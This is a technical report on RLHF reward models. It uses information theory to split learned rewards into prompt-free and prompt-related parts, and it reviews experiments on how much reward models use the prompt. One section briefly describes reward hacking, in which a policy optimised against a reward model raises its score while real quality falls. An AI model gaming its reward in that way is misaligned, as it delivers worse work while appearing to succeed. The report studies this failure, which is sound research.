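# Splitting learned rewards with information theory to make RLHF generalise

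## Reward models, preference data and the measures of information

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any pair of prompt and response a single score. They then use the scores to train the language model or to select among its responses. In this role the language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

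A reward model's scores matter most on prompts and responses that no annotator compared, but they can be wrong there. The model may have learned to give some responses, such as long ones, a high score whatever the prompt asks for. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed using information theory to split the learned reward into a prompt-free part, which depends on the response alone, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both prompt and response. Other researchers have applied similar mathematics to the reward model's internal representation or to particular attributes such as length.

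### How RLHF uses a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual pipeline in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the task, sample pairs of responses from it, and ask people to choose between them. Each resulting preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The developers fit a reward model to these pairs, then optimise the policy against it.

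The reward model is usually a language model with its next-token prediction layer replaced. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the replacement as a linear layer that turns the final hidden state, the network's internal vector at the last token, into one number. The model takes the prompt and response as a single text, and its design doesn't force the number to depend on the prompt.

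Developers use the scores in several ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model is accurate only near the responses in its training data, the objective subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from its starting point. In best-of-N, the policy samples N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the weights. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs with a simple classification loss. It doesn't need a reward model, but a reward model can supply the pairs. For example, Mao and colleagues sample responses to each prompt and give DPO the highest-scoring one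 as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

### The Bradley–Terry model and what it leaves open

To get from choices to scores, most reward training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

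The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1.39 means 80%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimises the average, over all preference pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Each pair's effect on the weights is scaled by 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.88 at a gap of −2, 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. A pair that the model already separates well therefore has almost no further influence, whichever feature separates it. If length alone produces a gap of 3, the model learns little more about the prompt from that pair.

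Now add to every reward some amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The new gap is

[r(x, chosen) + c(x)] − [r(x, rejected) + c(x)] = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected),

which is the old gap. The loss is the same for any choice of c, so the data cannot pin c down. What the preference pairs teach is the reward gap within a prompt, and a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another need not mean that the first response is better.

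For most uses this freedom is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards which differ by a function of the prompt, c(x), give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. The optimal policy is the same because c(x) adds the same amount to every policy's expected score on that prompt. The winner in Best-of-N does not change either. The offset matters when scores are compared across models or across prompts. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) considers an ensemble of reward models and shows that if each has its own c(x), the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless. It fixes the offset by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair.

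Selecting training data from a pool of many prompts is another such case. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, took six reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt, which left every ranking within a prompt unchanged. Yet the average helpfulness of the top-scoring 30% of the whole pool fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest fall was for a model trained on pairwise preferences. The offset that the loss leaves free can therefore be informative in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

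By contrast, adding an amount g(y) that depends only on the response changes the reward gap by g(chosen) − g(rejected), whatever the prompt. If g gives 0.01 points per word, a response 100 words longer than the other starts one point ahead, even when the prompt asks for a single sentence. All else being equal, that lead gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. The prompt-free reward gap is meant to capture the part of the full gap that depends only on the two responses. Subtracting it from the full gap leaves the prompt-related reward gap.

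### Entropy, mutual information and the chain rule

Information theory can measure how much information the prompt and the responses each provide about the preference. Let X be the prompt, Y the two responses in random order, and L the label recording whether the annotator chose the first or the second. The order is random because if the dataset always listed the chosen response first, L would be constant and there would be nothing to predict.

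The entropy of L measures the uncertainty about it in bits:

H(L) = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l), with the sum over the possible values l.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands on one side 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy H(L | Y) is the average uncertainty about L that remains for someone who has seen Y. Mutual information is the difference:

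I(L; Y) = H(L) − H(L | Y).

Mutual information is symmetric and never negative, and it is zero if and only if the two variables are independent. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) compares it with the correlation coefficient, which can miss nonlinear dependence, whereas mutual information detects every kind of statistical dependence. However, it requires a good estimate of the joint distribution, and with finite data it can be hard to tell a tiny value from zero. This is a serious problem for prompts and responses, which are long texts that seldom repeat.

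Conditional mutual information is what X adds for someone who already knows Y:

I(L; X | Y) = H(L | Y) − H(L | X, Y).

Add the last two definitions together, and H(L | Y) cancels. What is left is the chain rule:

I(L; X, Y) = I(L; Y) + I(L; X | Y).

The total information about the label is the information in the responses alone plus what the prompt adds to it. This sum is the natural starting point for separating prompt-free from prompt-related preference, but it divides information about a label and doesn't yet give a way to divide the score of a particular response.

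### A worked example

Take a dataset in which the chosen response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, and in which nothing else about the prompt or the responses helps to predict the choice. Before seeing the pair, an observer is 1 bit uncertain about the label. Once the observer knows which response is longer, the remaining uncertainty is that of an 80/20 coin:

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722 bits.

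Length therefore carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information about the label, so a rule that is right four times out of five removes only a little more than a quarter of the uncertainty. Mao and colleagues used the same 80/20 proportion in one of their test datasets.

In a second dataset, each prompt asks for either a short answer or a long one, equally often, and the annotator always picks the response that complies. The responses don't reveal which request the prompt made. Someone who sees only the responses can therefore do no better than guess the label, so I(L; Y) = 0. Someone who also sees the prompt can determine the label with certainty, so I(L; X | Y) = 1 bit. The prompt alone also gives no information about the label, because knowing that it asks for brevity doesn't help without seeing which response is shorter. The whole bit comes from combining the prompt with the responses,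 which is how conditional mutual information can be larger than unconditional mutual information.

Merging the two datasets gives a third, in which annotators again always follow the prompt, but now 80% of the prompts ask for a long answer and 20% for a short one.

| Dataset | Bits from the responses alone | Bits the prompt adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins 80% of the time, prompt irrelevant | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
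| Prompts ask for short or long equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% of prompts ask for long, 20% for short | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1 |

The responses alone carry 0.28 bits in both the top and bottom rows. In the top row, annotators tend to prefer longer responses for their length, whereas in the bottom row they have no such tendency and the 0.28 bits come from the mix of prompts. A reward model that uses only length is right on 80% of pairs in either dataset, but on only half of pairs with the middle row's prompts.

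The training loss does not prevent this outcome. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, show that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss raises a lower bound on I(L; X, Y), the total in the last column. The bound is H(L) minus the loss in bits. A length-only reward model does best when it scores the longer response 1.39 higher, which gives a loss of 0.50 in natural units, or 0.72 bits, and so a bound of 0.28 bits. On the bottom dataset, a model that reads the prompt could push the loss towards zero and the bound towards 1 bit. Training therefore favours using the prompt here, but only because length alone cannot predict every label.

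Real datasets may not apply even that pressure. Each pair of responses typically occurs only once, with one prompt, so a reward model can keep lowering its training loss from the responses alone, as Mao and colleagues observe. The responses identify the record, and the record determines the label. Measured over the training set, I(L; Y) is therefore the full bit, and by the chain rule the prompt adds nothing. The 0.72 bits in the table are a property of the distribution behind the data, which a finite sample shows only if similar responses appear under different prompts. Experiments are therefore needed to establish how far actual reward models neglect the prompt.

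### Why processing cannot add information

One more result matters for methods that work inside the reward model. The data processing inequality states that if Z depends on L only through Y, then

I(L; Z) ≤ I(L; Y).

The proof uses the chain rule to write the information that Y and Z together carry about L in two ways, as I(L; Z) + I(L; Y | Z) and as I(L; Y) + I(L; Z | Y). The last term is zero because Z adds no information about L once Y is known, and I(L; Y | Z) cannot be negative, so I(L; Z) is at most I(L; Y). *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) adds that this holds whether the processing is deterministic or random.

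A reward model processes its input in stages, from text to hidden state to score, and no stage can hold more information about the label than the one before it. The same is true of information about a spurious attribute, a property of the response that accompanies preference in the training data without being the reason for it. Li and colleagues apply this inequality to length. The preference that the model predicts can carry no more information about length than the hidden states from which it comes, so limiting the length information in the hidden states also limits how much can leak into the scores. The information bottleneck relies on the same fact. It trains a representation to keep what predicts the label and discard other information about the input, and later layers cannot recover what an earlier one has discarded, including any useful information lost in training.

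### Three meanings of "generalise"

Papers on reward models often claim better generalisation, and the word covers at least three different things.

Generalisation can mean accuracy on new prompts. The length-only model above fails at this when the mix of requests changes, even if the responses look just like those in training. This is the failure that the split into prompt-free and prompt-related reward addresses most directly.

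Generalisation can mean accuracy on responses from other sources, such as a different language model or a human writer, whose style and typical errors the training pairs did not cover. The usual test is RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues released in 2024. It measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher on chat, safety and reasoning prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused, and responses from 20 models as well as human writers. In most of its categories, the reward model must find the one correct response among four. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, partly because random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Both benchmarks change the prompts and the sources of the responses at once, so one cannot tell from a better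 score which kind of generalisation improved.

Finally, it can mean accuracy on responses found by optimising against the reward. Optimisation favours high-scoring responses, and some of the highest scores go to responses that the reward model overrates. This leads to reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises while real quality stalls or falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against those. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. In their setup, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

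More preference data helps, but perhaps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in true reward,

gain ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, p the share of all responses that are admissible for a given prompt, and s the spread of true rewards. Once the data term is the smaller of the two, going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million raises the ceiling by a factor of only about 1.4, if p is not too small. The derivation assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison teaches nothing about any response outside it. That rules out the very thing a reward model is for, and the ceiling should not be read as a law for real ones. Still, the same square-root-of-log shape fitted their experiments closely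 (R² of 97% to 99%), with language models as reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons.

How well a reward model's score on a benchmark of fixed responses predicts its performance under optimisation depends heavily on the method. Malik and colleagues ran Best-of-N with 16 candidates for 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the selected responses. They then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Most reward models with middling or good scores produced about equally good policies. But results dropped sharply when the reward model had started from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts than PPO used. In these cases, some of the top-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy.

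## How much reward models use the prompt

Mao and colleagues argue that a reward model can keep lowering its training loss without using the prompt, because almost every pair of responses appears in the data with only one prompt. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of inflation for a child, and the annotator prefers a plain answer to a technical one. The reward model can fit this pair by scoring plain answers higher in general. That rule increases the training loss only if the dataset also contains a similar pair with the opposite label, perhaps under a prompt from an economics student.

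The argument shows only what training allows. A reward model starts out as a language model, which has already learned a lot about which texts follow from which, so it may pick up on whether a response fits its prompt as easily as on the response's length. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on 6,667 preference pairs. When they scored responses under prompts taken from elsewhere in the data, the scores fell by about two standard deviations on average, so they still depended heavily on the prompt after pairwise training. Whether the reward gap also depends on the prompt is a separate question, and the published tests seem at first to disagree.

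### Swapping the prompt

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly released reward model, on two of the datasets used to train it. They measured the reward gap between the responses in each pair under the original prompt, then replaced only the prompt with others drawn at random from the dataset. The new gaps still centred on the original values. The evidence is a plot of means and standard deviations, with no count of how many pairs changed order. The test also covers only one model, which may have partly memorised these pairs, and one would expect the gaps to be most stable on memorised pairs.

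Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced prompts with random ones, but they looked at each response's score by itself. They used six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to score each response under its own prompt and under four random ones. The response's own prompt gave the highest of the five scores for 88% to 99% of responses, compared with 20% by chance. A random prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average, depending on the model. Even prompts that asked for something else on a related topic lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations.

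A control experiment replaced every response with the same polite stock reply. The original prompt then scored highest only 19% to 21% of the time. The original prompts therefore don't earn higher scores by themselves, so the drop in score comes from the mismatch between prompt and response.

Both results can be true of the same model. Say the chosen response scores 4 and the rejected one 2.5 under their own prompt, and a random prompt costs each of them 6 points. The scores become −2 and −3.5. Each response has lost a great deal, but the gap is 1.5 before and after. In symbols, if

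r(x′, y) = r(x, y) − m

for both responses, the penalty m cancels in the gap, just as an offset c(x) does. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski make this point about gap tests in general: they detect a mismatch only when it affects one response more than the other. QRM-Llama3-8B was not among their models, so a shared penalty is a likely explanation of its stable gaps and not an established one.

Like that offset, a shared penalty matters only when a developer compares scores across prompts. In another test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction and averaged the scores of each original prompt's responses. The correlation between these averages and average human ratings fell from 0.40–0.58 with the real prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15.

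The size of the penalty also depends on the marker that closes the response at the end of most of these models' inputs. Removing this marker shrank the penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four models and by 0.57 in a fifth. Part of what looks like sensitivity to relevance may therefore depend on the exact format of the training data.

### Missing prompts and wrong prompts

Removing the prompt has a different effect from replacing it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on reward models for mathematics. These models learn to predict whether a solution is correct, rather than which of two responses people prefer. An outcome model scores the whole solution, while a process model scores each step, and the researchers used the last step's score. Each model picked the best of several sampled solutions with the original question,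 with no question, and with a question from another problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four benchmarks, when the model picks from eight solutions.

| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
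| Skywork process model, 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |

With the Llama outcome model, selection adds 10.4 points when the question is included and 7.4 when it is missing. Xu and colleagues infer that these models mostly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that earlier work overstated the role of understanding the problem. The last column makes the stronger reading, that the models ignore the question, hard to accept. Such a model would pick the same solution whatever question it was given, but a wrong question eliminated the benefit for three of the four models.

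This is probably because a worked solution repeats much of its problem. If the question is missing, the model can recover the figures from the solution, whereas a wrong question contradicts them. Another of their tests, on a set of school-level word problems called GSM8K, fits this explanation, since changing the numbers in the question disturbed the scores more than deleting the question did. High accuracy without the prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model disregards prompts, because the response can reveal the prompt. The test also removed the question only at scoring time, from models that had trained with it, so a model trained on solutions alone might do better than the third column suggests.

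A shared penalty alone cannot explain the results for these Llama models. If a wrong question lowered the scores of all eight solutions by the same amount, their ranking would not change and selection would work as well as before. Instead, selection worked no better than picking a solution at random. The results may differ from those for QRM-Llama3-8B because of the material being scored. Whether a solution is correct depends on the details of the question, while two chat responses often differ in ways that are visible without the prompt. But these models were also trained differently, on correctness labels, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the material or the training is responsible.

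### Prompts that should reverse the ranking

Any test with random prompts is open to the objection that the correct reward gap is unclear when both responses are off topic. If the new prompt asks for a bread recipe and both responses explain tax law, one could argue that the gap should shrink to zero because both fail completely, or that it should stay because one explanation is still clearer. Annotators don't compare such pairs, so the data don't show which is right. Mao and colleagues count these combinations as meaningful queries, but a policy writes its responses for the prompt it is given, so its reward model seldom has to rank two off-topic responses. A stable gap may be reasonable in such cases. A fairer test uses two prompts that both responses answer but that call for opposite rankings.

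*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark built on this principle. Language models wrote four responses to each of a set of ordinary prompts, each response in a different style. The styles vary along five dimensions (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure), each with five levels, and any two styles differ by at least eight levels in total. A language model then read the four responses together and wrote a new prompt for each, meant to make that response the best of the four. In one set, all four responses define armed robbery. The terse, highly formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, so each of the benchmark's 1,097 sets contains four responses and twelve prompts.

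Each pair of responses appears twice, once under each response's prompt, and the correct answer is reversed the second time. A reward gap that doesn't depend on the prompt is therefore right once and wrong once, which makes the baseline accuracy exactly 50%. When the task is to pick the best of four, the baseline is 25%.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested four of the models that Zhou and Li used, although they specify version 0.2 of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns of figures come from the random-prompt test and the last two from the styled responses.

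| Reward model | Own prompt scores highest of five | Penalty for a random prompt (standard deviations) | Right order, two styles | Right pick, four styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 3.2 | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 3.3 | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 3.6 | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 1.1 | 62.7% | 39.3% |

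An accuracy of 70% means that the reward model reverses its ranking correctly for at least 40% of pairs. If it kept the same ranking for the other 60%, it would be right under one prompt and wrong under the other, which adds 30 points to the 40 from the correct reversals. Any wrong reversals would have to be offset by more correct ones. The same calculation gives at least 29% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and 25% for the Tulu model. So these models do use the prompt to rank responses, but even the best of them may rank up to 60% of pairs the same way whichever style the prompt asks for. The table also shows that recognising whether a response belongs to its prompt is easy. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B does this almost perfectly and penalises random prompts the most, yet it picks the right style out of four less than half the time.

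Some of the errors probably have causes other than neglect of the prompt. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the checking, while people inspected a 20% sample. In some sets, reasonable readers might disagree about which response suits the prompt best. A model can also use the prompt correctly and still miss a small difference between the responses. Skywork-V2 was right on 73% of chat pairs but only 66% of reasoning pairs, and Zhou and Li suggest that derivations and code leave less room for differences of style.

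Paraphrasing a prompt can also wrongly change how a reward model ranks responses. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses identically under all three wordings, but Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did so for only 58% of prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that rewording a prompt accounts for only about 3% of the variation in this model's scores, so small shifts are apparently enough to reorder responses with close scores. Some of the prompt-related variation in the reward gap is therefore not useful, because it comes from a request's wording rather than its content.

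Zhou and Li also asked Qwen3-235B, a much larger general language model, to rank the four responses directly. It did no better, scoring 69.8% on pairs, about the same as the best 8B reward model, and giving the same ranking under all three wordings only 16% of the time.

Training on such reversals did not solve the problem in a simple test by Mao and colleagues. They used SHP, a public preference dataset. For a random half of the pairs, they made a copy with swapped labels and an extra sentence in the prompt, which asked for a response as long or as short as possible, whichever favoured the originally rejected response. A gap that depends only on the responses cannot fit both versions of a pair. Yet after ordinary training of a 1-billion-parameter model, the prompt-free part dominated the gap by their measure, and it favoured the originally rejected responses. Average accuracy on RewardBench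 was 46.4%, against 52.0% for a model trained on the original data alone.

Both figures are close to the 50% that guessing would give, so the model was weak to begin with. The reversals were also crude, because the added sentence was always one of two. A model can learn what those two sentences mean for length without learning to read the rest of the prompt. It might learn more from reversals as varied as those in the styled benchmark, but this experiment does not test that.

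### Prompt-free preferences worth keeping

Mao and colleagues describe an ideal reward model as one whose preferences depend only on prompt-related information, and they treat a large prompt-free gap in either direction as a prejudice. Taken literally, this goes too far. Under almost any prompt, a reward model should prefer a clear response to a garbled one, and an accurate response to one full of invented facts. Someone who saw only the two responses could often pick the better one, so the responses alone carry information about the label that a good reward model should use.

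The mathematics results give some idea of how much such information can help. Without the question, the Llama outcome model kept 7.4 of the 10.4 points of accuracy that selection had added. Some of that gain can come from quality that is visible without the prompt, since a step that contradicts the previous one is a bad sign whatever the problem is. Not all of it does, because the solutions also reveal much of the question.

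Other prompt-free preferences have no such defence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that a group of surface features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and at −0.12 with those of people. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. For example, a reward model built on Llama tends to favour Llama's responses more than other reward models do. No user's request could justify this preference, which persists when the researchers separate models by their preference data.

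Whether to trust a prompt-free preference should depend on whether it would hold for the prompts the reward model will be used on. A preference for fluent responses holds for almost all prompts, with rare exceptions such as a request to imitate a beginner's English. A preference for long responses learned from a dataset in which 80% of prompts ask for them is sound only if the prompts in use have a similar mix. The same prompt-free gap can therefore be harmless in one application and cause errors in another.

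Even a sound preference, such as one for fluent answers, can hinder a reward model's training. When a clear, relevant answer is preferred to a garbled, irrelevant one, the label is right, but the model can learn it from fluency alone, so the pair teaches it little about the prompt. The prompt-free gap in training data is therefore worth examining even when it doesn't reflect a prejudice.

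## Defining prompt-free and prompt-related reward

To measure the prompt-free gap, one needs a rule for how much of a given reward gap comes from the responses alone. Mao and colleagues start from the additive form

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y).

Here r₂ is the prompt-free reward and r₁ the prompt-related reward. The reward gap splits in the same way:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [r₁(x, y₁) − r₁(x, y₂)] + [r₂(y₁) − r₂(y₂)].

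The equation alone does not determine r₁ and r₂. Suppose a response scores 5 under one prompt and 3 under another. Setting r₂ to 4 gives prompt-related rewards of 1 and −1, setting it to 3 gives 2 and 0, and setting it to 100 gives −95 and −97. All three choices satisfy the equation because r₁ is the total reward minus r₂. A definition needs a further condition to pick one of them.

### Why not the average reward

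Mao and colleagues reject the obvious definition of r₂(y), the average reward of y over the prompts that could have led to it, because a few extreme rewards can dominate that average. In their counterexample, one response earns a reward of a million under 0.1% of prompts and scores slightly lower than another response under the remaining 99.9%. The rare prompts add 1,000 points to its average, so its average is much higher, even though the reward model almost always scores the other response higher.

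No real reward model produces a gap of a million, but smaller gaps cause the same problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 10 already gives a preference probability above 99.99%. Raising the gap to 20 barely changes that probability but doubles the prompt's contribution to the average. A few prompts with very large gaps can therefore outweigh many with small gaps in the opposite direction.

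Mao and colleagues also object that rewards under different prompts share no common zero, because the training loss leaves a free offset c(x) for each prompt. Suppose y₁ mostly appears with prompts about cooking and y₂ with prompts about tax, and the model happens to score everything about cooking 5 points higher. The average for y₁ then includes most of those 5 points, even though they have nothing to do with y₁. Such differences between topics are plausible. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied six reward models and found that a linear model using a numerical summary of each prompt's text explained 7% to 31% of the variance in prompts' average scores.

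This second objection is easy to fix. If both averages use the same prompts with the same weights, the offsets cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. This is equivalent to averaging the gap instead of the reward. The counterexample is the stronger objection because it still applies after this change: a gap of a million distorts an average of gaps just as badly.

Different data could also supply a common zero. Ordinary preference pairs compare responses to the same prompt, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows comparisons across prompts. Annotators could judge whether a recipe answers its request better than a tax explanation answers another. The loss would then contain r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂), in which the offsets no longer cancel, so the data would determine how they differ.

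### The balance condition

Mao and colleagues average preferences instead of rewards. Write d for the prompt-free gap between y₁ and y₂. They define it as the number for which

average over prompts of σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − d) = 1/2.

A candidate d can be checked by subtracting it from the gap under every prompt, converting each remainder to a preference probability, and averaging the probabilities. If the average is one half, the remainders favour neither response overall, so d passes the check. The remainder under a particular prompt is then the prompt-related gap for that prompt.

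Exactly one value of d satisfies the condition. Raising d lowers the probability under every prompt, so the average is continuous and strictly decreasing in d. Suppose all rewards lie within a range of width R, so that every gap lies between −R and R. At d = −R no remainder is negative, so the average is at least one half, and at d = R no remainder is positive, so the average is at most one half. The average therefore equals one half for some d from −R to R, and for only one such d because it is strictly decreasing.

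Take three equally likely prompts, with gaps of 10, 0 and 0.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gap minus d, with d = 1.10 | 8.90 | −1.10 | −1.10 | 2.23 |
| Remaining preference for y₁ | 99.99% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The mean gap is 3.33, but d is only about 1.10. If the gap under prompt A were 10 million, the mean would rise to 3.3 million, but d would stay at 1.10 because a probability cannot exceed 1. In the counterexample, if the response with the rare million-point lead loses by one point under all other prompts, d is −1.00, which favours the response that nearly always wins.

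On a conference slide, Mao and colleagues explain the prompt-free gap as showing which response the reward model prefers if the prompt is unknown. The sign of d does show this, because d is positive whenever the average preference for y₁, before any subtraction, exceeds one half. The size of d is harder to interpret. In the example, d is 1.10, but the average preference for y₁ is 67%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.69. Subtracting 0.69 from every gap would still leave y₁ ahead with an average preference of 56%. The preference under prompt A is so close to certainty that subtraction hardly changes it, so the preferences under the other two prompts have to fall further to bring the average down to one half.

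When the gaps under different prompts are similar, d is close to the mean gap, because σ is almost a straight line over short distances. When the gaps are far apart, σ acts more like a switch between 0 and 1, and d moves towards the median. d is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the centre of a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, an estimate known to resist outliers.

### Which prompts count

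The value of d depends on which prompts are averaged and how they are weighted. Suppose the gap is 10 under some prompts and 0 under all others. The table shows how d changes as the first group grows.

| Share of prompts with a gap of 10 | Mean gap | d |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 33% | 3.33 | 1.10 |
| 40% | 4.00 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 60% | 6.00 | 8.39 |

An increase from 40% to 60% raises the mean gap by half but raises d more than fivefold. The drawback of d's resistance to outliers is that when the prompts fall into two groups of similar size, a modest change in the mix can change d a lot.

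Even a reward model that follows every request correctly can have a large prompt-free gap, d. For example, a model might score a long response 3 points above a short one when the prompt asks for length, and 3 points below it when the prompt asks for brevity. If the two requests are equally common, d is 0. If 80% of prompts ask for length, d is 2.49 in favour of the long response, and if 80% ask for brevity, d is 2.49 in favour of the short one. The reward model is identical in all three cases. With 80% asking for length, the prompt-related gap under those prompts is only 0.51, which corresponds to a 62% preference for the long response, although the model's choice depends entirely on the prompt. A large d is therefore not enough to show that a model favours one response regardless of the prompt.

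Mao and colleagues accept this dependence and treat the prompt-free reward as a result of both the reward model and the data distribution. They weight each prompt by its probability given the two responses, P(x | y₁, y₂). By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x), so a prompt gets more weight the more often users ask it and the more likely it is to produce these two responses.

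Taken literally, this rule can leave very few prompts. For example, two detailed explanations of how to descale a particular coffee machine are likely under a handful of requests and almost impossible under the rest. If only one prompt has any weight, the condition becomes σ(gap − d) = 1/2, so d equals the whole gap and the prompt-related gap is zero. The split would then label the preference as prompt-free even if it depended heavily on the prompt.

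Giving every prompt in the dataset equal weight avoids this, but most of the prompts would then have nothing to do with coffee machines, and it is unclear what the correct gap is when both responses are off topic. A useful set contains varied prompts that both responses could plausibly answer. Ordinary preference datasets rarely contain several such prompts for the same pair, so in practice the result depends on how one approximates the weights.

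### One number per pair, but no score per response

In the additive form, each response has a prompt-free score r₂(y), and d is the difference between two such scores. The prompt-free gap between y₁ and y₃ would then equal the gap between y₁ and y₂ plus the gap between y₂ and y₃. The following example, constructed for this report rather than taken from Mao and colleagues, uses three equally likely prompts and three responses to show that this can fail.

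| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward under prompt A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward under prompt B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reward under prompt C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0 |

Between y₁ and y₂, the gaps are 10, 0 and 0, so d is 1.10. Between y₂ and y₃ they are 0, 10 and 0, which also gives 1.10. Between y₁ and y₃ they are 10, 10 and 0, and d is 8.90. If d were a difference of scores, this last value would be the sum of the other two, 2.20, so no assignment of scores to the three responses can produce all three values. The average gaps do add up, at 3.33, 3.33 and 6.67.

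Prompt-free preferences can be cyclic. Suppose the responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ have rewards of 6, 3 and 0 under one prompt, 0, 6 and 3 under a second, and 3, 0 and 6 under a third. Then y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁, each under two of the three prompts and with a d of 1.90 in the winner's favour. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, with prompts as the voters. All three responses have an average reward of 3, so an average would rate them as equal.

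How much this matters depends on how d is used. Mao and colleagues compute d for each preference pair to decide which pairs to train on, so they need only one number per pair. Their mutual-information argument requires d to be independent of the prompt, which it is. But a developer who wanted to subtract a prompt-free score from each response's reward, for instance before choosing the best of 32 samples, could not in general get that score from d.

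The discrepancy also shrinks as the gaps get smaller. If every reward in the table were a tenth as large, the three values of d would be 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67, so the first two would nearly sum to the third. The discrepancy is serious only when the gaps differ between prompts by several points.

### When length multiplies the rest of the reward

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the additive form may not hold for real rewards, and they also test a multiplicative case, in which the reward is the length of the response times a prompt-related score. Strictly speaking, the additive equation always holds, because any reward can be written as any function of the response plus a remainder. But it may be wrong to interpret the two parts as separate influences, one from the responses and one from the prompt.

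The difficulty appears in a simple version of such a reward, where the reward is length, in hundreds of words, times a score s that depends on the prompt and is the same for both responses. If the responses have 300 and 100 words, the reward gap is 3s − s = 2s.

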